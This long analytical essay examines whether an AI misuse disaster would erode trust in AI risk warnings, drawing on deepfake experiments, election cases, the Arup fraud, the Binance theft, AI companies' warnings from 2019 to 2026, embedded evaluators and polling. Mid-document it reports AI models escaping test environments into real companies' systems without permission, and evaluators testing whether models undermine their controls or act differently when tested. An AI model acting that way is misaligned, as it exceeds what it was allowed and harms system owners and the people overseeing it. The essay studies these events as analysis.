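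A company could dismiss a genuine leak about its AI as fake. Suppose an employee releases a screen recording of an AI system evading its controls. To use invented figures, a viewer initially thinks there is a 2% chance that the system evades its controls. She expects such a recording to appear 50% of the time if it does and 1% of the time if it does not. Seeing the recording would raise her belief to about 50%. If she comes to think that someone would produce a fake 20% of the time when the system does not evade its controls, the same recording would raise her belief to only about 5%.

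Evidence about AI can be easier to check than a video of a politician, because investigators can often rerun a test on the same model but can't repeat the event in the video. The liar's dividend would be largest where only the company had access to the model and could refuse a second test.

### Less trust but more reliance

A large experiment with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung suggests that fakes can also make a good source more valuable. In early 2025, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026, *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*) gave 17,199 of the newspaper's readers one of two picture quizzes. Readers who had to pick out AI-generated images got only 28% of the answers right, while those who had to say where real photographs came from got 88% right.

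The AI quiz made readers considerably more concerned about misinformation and slightly lowered their trust in every news source the economists asked about, including Süddeutsche Zeitung. But over the next three days, these readers visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more than the others. Five months later, they were about a third less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which fakes make all sources less reliable, but a newspaper that can check pictures loses less reliability than its rivals, so readers need it more.

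If trust means willingness to rely on someone, these readers said they had less of it but acted as if they had more. Asking people about their trust and observing their behavior can therefore give different results. The table compares how stated trust changed in the experiments that measured it.

| Experiment | People | What the researchers varied | Effect on stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| British experiment with the Obama video | 2,005 | Whether viewers saw the reveal | Trust in news on social media lower by about 0.015 points on a four-point scale, through uncertainty |
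| Schiff and colleagues | 15,287 | How a politician responded to a scandal | Generally no effect on trust in the media |
| Grohmann and colleagues | 182 | A deepfake claim or an apology | No significant effect on trust in the media |
| United States, Poland and Hong Kong | 6,127 | Measures against misinformation | Mostly no significant effect on trust in institutions |
| Campante and colleagues | 17,199 | An AI quiz or a geography quiz | Trust in news sources lower by about 0.05 standard deviations |

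These effects are tiny, but each experiment involved only one brief encounter, and none led to a financial loss or a lost election. The German readers were also unusual, since 94% were subscribers who already trusted the newspaper highly. When the economists surveyed a different group in February 2026, they found no lasting rise in concern about misinformation. The experiments can't rule out a collapse of trust after a disaster, but they suggest that awareness of fakes is not enough to cause one. People who trusted a source before the disaster might rely on it more afterwards, but few people have such a source for AI safety.

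### Elections since 2024

Many experts expected AI to disrupt the elections of 2024. The World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation among the most severe short-term risks to the world that year, according to Grohmann and colleagues. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) refers to documented AI interference in several countries' elections. But shortly before the American vote, R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* called deepfakes of the presidential candidates "few and inconsequential" and fakes about the voting process a greater worry.

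The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, describes the public discussion as skewed. It lists several possible reasons, including self-serving claims by companies and academics, political opportunism, competition for attention and genuine concern. It also warns that the focus on elections may distract people from other harms. If voters remember 2024 as the year a predicted AI disaster did not happen, the experts' warnings could contribute to a cry-wolf effect, even without a misuse disaster.

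Romania came closer than most countries to the imagined disaster. Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist who had campaigned largely on TikTok, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December, two days before the run-off. Its ruling referred to the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign.

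How much AI contributed is disputed. The intelligence reports declassified by the Romanian presidency dealt mainly with coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers, neither of which requires AI-generated content. The court's words could apply to the algorithm that recommends videos as easily as to fabricated recordings. Some Romanians blamed Russia or TikTok, while Georgescu called the annulment a coup. In the rerun of May 2025 another nationalist, George Simion, won the first round but lost the run-off. The authorities had acted against what they saw as manipulation, and part of the public then distrusted them. A government that suspended AI services after a disaster could meet the same reaction.

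Political loyalty also affected how people judged a deepfake from Sudan's civil war. In March 2024 the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould shared a recording that was supposedly of the head of Sudan's army, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators found that it was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined the replies and found that people generally distrusted the recording, but mostly because it didn't fit their political views, a reason that would also lead them to reject a genuine recording. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI.

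*Liar's dividend* cites New York Times reporting that AI-generated videos were so common during the 2026 Iran war that people mistook real ones for fakes. One of the real videos they doubted was meant to show that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was alive.

American parties meanwhile began to use deepfakes openly. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes a video by the Republican committee for Senate elections in which a fake James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reads out the real man's old social media posts. The video has a small label in a corner disclosing that it was generated by AI. Such a video seems unlikely to produce a shared scandal about AI, because each side would blame the other party before blaming the technology.

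### Fraud and the Binance theft

It is hard to say how much fraud victims lose because of AI. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses from internet crime in 2024, but sorted them by type of crime, not by whether the criminals used AI. Even a complete count of AI-enabled scams would overstate AI's effect, because criminals could have carried out some of them without it.

The fraud against the British engineering company Arup in January 2024 shows how AI can make a scam more convincing. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's finance chief in Britain, and suspected a scam. The criminals then invited the employee to a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like several colleagues. The employee made transfers totaling about $25 million and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. *From AI-Generated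 Content to Agentic Action* cites the case as an example of how AI can fabricate a person's identity.

AI was probably essential here, since it overcame a suspicion that the message alone had raised. But the victim was one company, and the loss was about 0.15% of the FBI's total for that year, so most people could read about it without changing how they banked.

In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a far larger theft but one that was harder to blame on AI. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's November report on Binance's own investigation, the attackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

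The AI tool belonged to Binance. *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) quotes the security executive Ori Segal, who thought that the victim's use of AI was the only new element and that the attackers could have managed every other step without AI.

All these accounts can be true, but people may blame different parties depending on which account they focus on. Someone who accepts the FBI's finding can blame a hostile state and want better defences against it. Someone who thinks first of the interviews can blame Binance's staff or its security rules. Only someone who focuses on the hijacked tool has much reason to distrust AI, and that person might reasonably worry more about losing control of it. Outsiders turned a company's own AI tool against the company, which is misuse rather than misalignment but still shows that an owner's control over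 an AI tool can fail.

The theft is too recent to show any lasting effect on trust. It does show that a loss of several billion dollars can be large enough to count as a warning shot and still do poorly on the attribution condition that advocates of a halt set for such events.

### How large an event would have to be

The number of victims probably matters more than the total loss, since distrust after Madoff's fraud spread mainly among people near his victims. If an AI-enabled fraud took $2,000 from one in twenty American households, the total would be about $13 billion, roughly twice the Binance loss. If the victims were scattered at random, someone who knew 50 households would have a 92% chance of knowing at least one victim. This is only a rough guide to the scale needed for widespread distrust, and real victims would cluster by bank, age and region.

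There is no equivalent sum for disinformation. A false recording would probably have to change something hard to reverse, such as the outcome of an election or a decision to go to war. Even then, people in the country would need to agree that the recording was fake, and the Sudanese and Romanian cases suggest that they might not.

AI's role would also have to be clear soon after the event. It was clear in the Arup fraud because the fake colleagues persuaded the employee to pay. In a larger case, investigators would need to establish that the fraud could not have worked without AI. Otherwise the first effect in the chain, a loss of trust in AI companies, would probably be small.

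Distrust of the people who warn about AI would require something more, such as the discovery that experts had vouched for the model. If a government safety institute had approved a system a week before criminals used it to empty bank accounts, a loss well below $13 billion might discredit the institute with the politicians who rely on its reports, even if most voters had never heard of it.

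## How AI companies' warnings were received, 2019 to autumn 2026

AI companies have warned about their own products since 2019. No misuse disaster preceded any of these warnings, so a disaster can't explain why people doubted them. Judging step 6 of the claim requires knowing how people treat such warnings when there has been no disaster, and the companies' record is the most direct evidence of that.

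### GPT-2 and the extinction statement

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page of fairly coherent prose. It held back the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. As evidence it published samples, including a news story about unicorns that spoke English. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and others complained that they couldn't study the danger without the model. Over the next nine months the company released larger and larger versions, and two students built their own copy of the full one. When OpenAI published the full version in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

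OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019 and presented the delay as a precaution. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release, but OpenAI later released it without visible harm. Doubters still cite the episode, although fraudsters did take up language models once better ones existed.

The next famous warning came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It gave no evidence, date or mechanism, which made it easy for people with different worries to sign. Researchers who studied bias and other existing problems replied that the companies were drawing attention away from harm their products already did. Governments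 were more receptive, and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risk at a British summit that November.

The companies themselves kept developing AI. In an open letter two months before the statement, Elon Musk and others had called for a pause in training more powerful systems. Serazio (2026), in the Fortune commentary *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment came after that letter.

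### Hacking by people, then by models

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The company described the campaign stage by stage and admitted that Claude had sometimes invented findings. But it left out the technical traces that security specialists normally share to help others look for the same attackers. Several specialists doubted that the hacking was as automated as Anthropic claimed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would restrict freely available models. A committee of the House of Representatives held a hearing in December.

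In April 2026, Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding security flaws for a general release. It first gave access to selected technology companies and other organisations so that they could repair their software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, but that it could describe only a few because most had not yet been repaired. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, called the announcement overblown. Other sceptics showed that much smaller models could find some of the same flaws when given the relevant code.

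In 2019 OpenAI had little to show except samples of prose, but this time outsiders could check part of the claim. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model on a simulated corporate network and reported that it completed all 32 steps of an attack in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network.

Both of those warnings were mainly about misuse, while the following summer's disclosures concerned things models did without anyone asking them to. The Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems.

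Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, covers four cases. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

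These incidents come closer than anything before them to the evidence imagined in step 5. The owners of the affected systems could check their own records, so the evidence is more than a company's opinion. However, a sceptic could accept every fact and still attribute the incidents entirely to the configuration error.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in seven posts on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake, and that he didn't think private companies should make this decision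 alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the posts drew 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as an earlier safety-related resignation from OpenAI drew. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan under which the company would keep building. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

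Coxon's evidence was his own testimony about what the people building AI believe. He released no test results or internal documents about a particular model, so readers could check little of what he posted.

A backlash followed within weeks. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes accounts on X that accused people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign, either for left-wing and globalist causes or to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated were spreading this story, and that it had reached the White House. He is not neutral either, since he runs a watchdog group that campaigns against the companies, and he grants that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI.

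If Johnston is right, some of the politicization the claim predicts after a misuse disaster began without one. The accusation of a paid campaign targeted former employees and non-profits as well as the companies. This resembles the spread of distrust in step 3, except that no scandal triggered it.

### Why people doubted the warnings

Critics that autumn often used the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who call their product a threat to humanity are also calling it supremely important and worth unprecedented investment. He doesn't accuse Coxon or Hubinger of lying. Serazio, a professor of communication, also thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Large sums were at stake when Anthropic sold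 shares to the public on 19 November. In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket* reports that the banks were collecting $550 million in fees.

Seymour also argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has, so people who fear misaligned goals are mistaking a regular pattern in its output for a cause. If he is right, the warnings are wrong whatever the motives of the people who gave them. But his argument is not very reassuring after the test incidents, because the models entered other people's systems whether or not "goal" is the right word for what drove them.

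Critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does. The freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) lists copyright theft, bias and environmental damage in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) adds that exaggerating AI's abilities has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. If so, even an honest warning could do harm by making AI sound more capable than it is.

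Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms, in three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured public concern, not what legislators or editors spend their time on.

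Some critics suspect that the companies want regulation that suits them. Large firms can afford compliance costs that would put a small rival out of business. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already making the industry more concentrated and less open. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) similarly argues, from the left, that the threat of apocalypse misdirects both regulation and opposition.

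The companies' behaviour fits this theory only partly. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California safety bill, and Anthropic gave it guarded support after amendments. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the largest developers, and a company hoping to weaken small competitors had little reason to want it. The theory fits better with proposals to restrict open models, which anyone can download and run without paying the big companies.

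### Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives three reasons in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* for thinking that the charges of hype, distraction and regulatory capture are all clearly false.

Alexander's first point is that experts outside the big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and Bengio turned to activism the same year. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI without signing a promise not to criticise it. Alexander also gives LeCun as a counterexample,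 since he now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried.

Academics with no ties to AI companies also believe that AI poses a risk of extinction, and a company's share price can't explain why. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies invented the danger, as Ball suggests in the Prospect essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which calls extinction a story that the AI industry imposed.

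Alexander's second reason is that AI executives said the same things before they had anything to sell. Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence at length with others in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In a 2017 interview, as an OpenAI employee, he said he hoped developers could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the coalition would help the company raise money and win.

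The history makes it very unlikely that Amodei made up his fears for investors. It is weaker evidence of why a company publicises such fears when it does, or why it words them as it does. The belief and the financial interest also tend to occur in the same people, even if neither caused the other, because people who expected AI to be immensely powerful were the most likely to found AI companies.

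His third reason is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Sanders's response supports him, since the senator took the insiders' admissions as grounds for banning what the companies want to build. Oddly, Serazio's own research supports him too. Serazio studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that companies don't normally advertise AI to customers as lethal. Investors may react differently, because they can profit from a powerful technology without liking it.

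All three reasons concern motive. They don't show that the danger is real, and they mostly don't answer the distraction complaint, because a sincere warning takes up as much news coverage as a cynical one. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that Hubinger and his colleagues are sincere but sees no reason to believe their claims. He argues that almost everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, an online intellectual movement that has discussed AI catastrophe for many years.

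An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a listener is certain that insiders are sincere. She thinks 90% of such communities would come to fear AI if the danger were real, and 60% would even if it weren't, because they attract people who already fear it. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so their warning raises her belief from 2% to about 3%. Her belief also ended at about 3% in the earlier example, where she distrusted the source.

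The survey in Alexander's first point helps here because conference researchers are a much broader group than the Rationalists. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 90% chance that most of these researchers would be this worried if the danger were real, and a 30% chance if it were not. Their view then has a ratio of 3. If the two groups' views were independent evidence, together they would raise her belief to about 8%. But the groups read and talk to each other, so the figure should be lower.

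### Whether this is a cry-wolf effect

Jones accuses the industry of crying wolf, a term that has become common. In late 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said people discounted the warnings because companies kept releasing new systems and the world did not end. But a cry-wolf effect requires earlier warnings that proved false, and there are few of them.

| Warning | What would have counted against it | Position in late 2026 |
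|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | No serious misuse after release | OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by that November |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Nothing specific, since it gave no date or probability | Unresolved |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Proof that people had done most of the hacking | Not refuted, but hard for outsiders to check |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Poor results in outside tests | British government testers found strong hacking ability |
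| Test incidents, 2026 | No trace of a break-in | Four companies reported break-ins by their own models |
| Hubinger's estimate, 2026 | Very little, even if humanity survives until 2036 | Unresolved |

The GPT-2 warning is the closest to a false alarm, but OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible. Jones's examples include warnings about jobs and loss of control, but also Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse and Musk's forecast of a human landing on Mars. The last three are failed promises by other people about other technologies, so anyone who disbelieves Hubinger because of them is extending their distrust of those technologists to him.

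Jones wrote in October 2026 that none of the feared things, including loss of control, had happened. The companies had disclosed the test incidents over the previous three months. He may have meant something far worse than a model entering a few systems before people stopped it, which would be a reasonable use of the phrase. But if only a catastrophe counts, every warning that isn't followed by one will look false. Jones still calls the existential threat "very real", and he objects to exaggeration because it weakens the case for acting on that threat.

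Surviving the next ten years would be only weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate. Suppose a listener thinks the true risk over the decade is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. If humanity survives, she should still give the higher figure a chance of about 47% (0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999)), because survival was likely in both cases. Most people won't do this calculation and may just remember that someone predicted extinction and it didn't happen, much as people in the tornado surveys formed impressions of false alarms that were only weakly related to the official record.

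Most of the doubt in autumn 2026 was distrust of the companies' motives, and some was serious disagreement about how AI works. A cry-wolf effect could still develop if researchers attach dates to their warnings and those dates pass without the predicted harm.

### Companies as witnesses to their own products

Distrust of an AI company's motives is hard to overcome because the company could profit from calling its model dangerous or from calling it safe. Critics see a warning as advertising and a reassurance as an attempt to protect sales, so someone who suspects both motives learns almost nothing from either statement.

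Many people would expect an AI company that believed its own warning to stop, so continuing to build AI makes the warning harder to believe. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes the case for stopping in its title. Insiders answer that if one company stopped, a less careful competitor would take the lead, but a company could say this whether or not it believed in the danger.

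The company also holds most of the evidence, and readers have to take on trust whatever it doesn't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and judged it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been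 more informative.

The public wording was accurate, at least for the central estimate, but it made progress sound slower and more certain than the private version did. A company exaggerating AI's power to attract investors would probably have done the opposite. The episode is therefore some evidence against the theory that the warnings were a sales pitch, but it is also a reason to trust the company less.

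Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic also warned investors, stating in its share prospectus that it might imminently reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Such a statement carries some weight because American law punishes companies that mislead investors. But lawyers also fill prospectuses with every risk they can think of, and many investors would see this one as a reason to buy. In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the company's message to investors differed from what it says elsewhere.

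### What evaluators with inside access can publish

If nobody believes what an AI company says, confirmation from outsiders might help. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and in October Anthropic began giving that access to a team from METR. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners regulators place in banks. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

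Testers need inside access because they miss a good deal when they see only a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught that summer's incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because it arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on how a company monitors its models, which testers can't learn from the model itself. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

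In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, but METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers could not judge for themselves whether METR had chosen the right one.

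OpenAI's arrangement is more restricted. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

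Two of the assessors have described their terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so it can at least tell readers what it wasn't allowed to examine.

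Critics have also questioned how independent the evaluators are. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and the two organisations are socially close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally, but friendships can also influence evaluators.

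Before Russia invaded Ukraine, satellite companies let the public see their photographs of Russian troops. Outside evaluators given access to an AI company can't show the public their evidence, so they ask the public to trust them instead of the company. This is still an improvement if the evaluators have less to gain than the company. METR was willing to say that Anthropic should have described its speed-up differently, which counts in METR's favour.

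The evaluators could not fully control how a misuse disaster would affect that trust. Apollo's pilot covers whether models subvert human control, not how criminals use them. If thieves used an OpenAI model to empty millions of bank accounts next spring, many people would probably remember only that safety experts had been inside the company and had not prevented it.

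## Public opinion and government action in late 2026

Trust in AI companies was already low by the end of 2026, even though there had been no misuse disaster. Ludwig (2026) reported in *Key finding*, published by the Pew Research Center on 4 December, that few Americans had confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests. Yet 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast" in an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). This suggests that distrust of the companies did not make people ignore the danger from AI.

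Low trust in the companies also limits how much trust a disaster could destroy at step 2. Most of any further loss would have to be of trust in governments and independent researchers.

### Dislike of the companies and support for limits

The British public had a similar view of the companies. Hale (2026) reported on 2 October, in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, that three in five were not fans of the large AI firms. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) described August surveys on both sides of the Atlantic that found people wary of AI and of the executives promoting it. Johnson (2026) wrote in October, in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, that most American voters didn't trust AI company leaders to make decisions in society's best interests.

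These polls measured different things. Pew's wording, about acting in the public's best interests, mainly concerns intentions. On 13 November, YouGov asked Americans for a single overall rating (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026), which can't separate honesty from ability. "Too fast" is also ambiguous, since someone might say it out of fear for their job without ever having thought about misalignment.

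Separate polls also can't show whether the people who distrust the companies are the same people who worry about AI. If 60% of a population distrusts AI companies and 64% thinks AI is developing too fast, the overlap could be anywhere from 24% to 60% of the population. At the low end, only 40% of those who distrust the companies would think AI was developing too fast, compared with 100% of the rest, which would support the claim. At the high end, the figures would be 100% and 10%, which would contradict it.

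The 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed is more useful because it asked the same Americans both kinds of question. Those who trusted AI companies less were more likely to support restrictions. The researchers had expected this because, in other industries, people who distrusted business were more likely to support limits on fossil fuels and punitive environmental policies. Seeing AI as risky and trusting the government each predicted support for both soft regulation, such as slowing development, and strong regulation, such as banning some AI systems.

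Distrust of the companies seems to go with wanting limits more than with ignoring the danger. But the survey covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether a disaster would raise support for limits by making people angry at the companies or lower it by making them doubt warnings. A survey that followed the same people through a large AI scandal could separate the two effects.

It would also need to ask about university researchers and government testing institutes, because step 3 of the claim depends on how trust in them changes. Questions about company leaders reveal little about that.

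### Fatalism and fear messages

Someone who believes nobody can slow AI development could still tell a pollster that it is moving too fast. To identify such fatalists, pollsters would also have to ask respondents whether they think anyone can slow it down.

In June 2025 Pew found that nearly six in ten Americans felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their own lives, and about six in ten wanted more. People who want more control haven't obviously given up on it, though they may not expect to get it. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. They found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment and 30% were comfortable, but people were generally open to AI doing medical and administrative work if humans oversaw it. Respondents evidently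 valued human supervision of a hospital's AI. The survey didn't cover systems more capable than their supervisors, and people might be less hopeful about supervising those.

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte published a theory of why frightened people act or give up. According to the theory, people who hear a frightening message first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they think both are true, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

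The last possibility matters for the claim because a person who feels helpless may say she distrusts the experts. A pollster would record this as lost trust, but restoring the experts' reputation might do little to change her answer.

The evidence supports part of this theory. In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok reanalysed experiments that had varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it. A stronger threat changed behaviour by about 0.31 standard deviations when people could do something effective, and had no significant effect when they could not. A larger 2015 review by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, covering more than 27,000 participants, was more favourable to frightening messages, which worked on average and worked better when they included advice on what to do. The review found no circumstances in which such messages reliably backfired. Bleak warnings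 may therefore have no effect more often than they do harm.

Most of these studies concern health, where a person can stop smoking or book a test. An individual can't do anything comparable about a misaligned AI system, so the useful actions are mostly political, such as voting. Hubinger's statement in September was close to the worst case in Witte's theory, because he gave a high chance of extinction and admitted that his company had no plan yet. Campaigners for a ban at least offer people something to support. The encryption warning in December also came with instructions, which may partly explain why organisations responded so quickly.

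### Trump, the midterms and party politics

President Trump changed his tone on AI several times that autumn. On 14 September, six days after Coxon resigned, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

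This shift was limited. Trump could accept guardrails against fraud or hacking and still think extinction was a fantasy, and within weeks he had again ruled out strong regulation. But politicization depends heavily on cues from party leaders, and his cue had changed in under two months. By November, Republicans who had followed him in September had some permission to worry.

Concern about AI had not clearly divided voters by party. Pew's June 2025 survey found that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. But in another Pew survey that year, 54% of Republicans and only 36% of Democrats trusted the American government to regulate AI effectively. This complicates the finding by Bullock and colleagues that people who trust the government are more inclined to support regulation. Their data came from 2023, under a Democratic president, and a Democrat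 in 2025 could want strict rules while doubting that the Trump administration would enforce them. A change of president could reverse which party has more trust in the government to regulate AI, even if people learned nothing new about the technology.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale noted that candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. A voter can share all of these concerns about AI's present effects without having any view on misalignment. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that groups funded by the AI industry had done poorly and groups favouring safety rules had done well.

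Strong AI legislation had become much more likely, according to Transformer, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. The new Congress takes office in January 2027 and would be inclined to act on a well-supported warning that month, though the president would be inclined to resist. Public distrust would be a fairly small part of the problem.

### Two messages about encryption

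Governments faced a stronger test of how they treat an AI warning in the first week of December. Banks, websites and phones use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys and verify identities. Most of it relies on RSA or elliptic curves, two methods built on problems that ordinary computers are believed to be too slow to solve. A large quantum computer could solve them, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian standards in the United States, has approved post-quantum replacements based on different mathematics.

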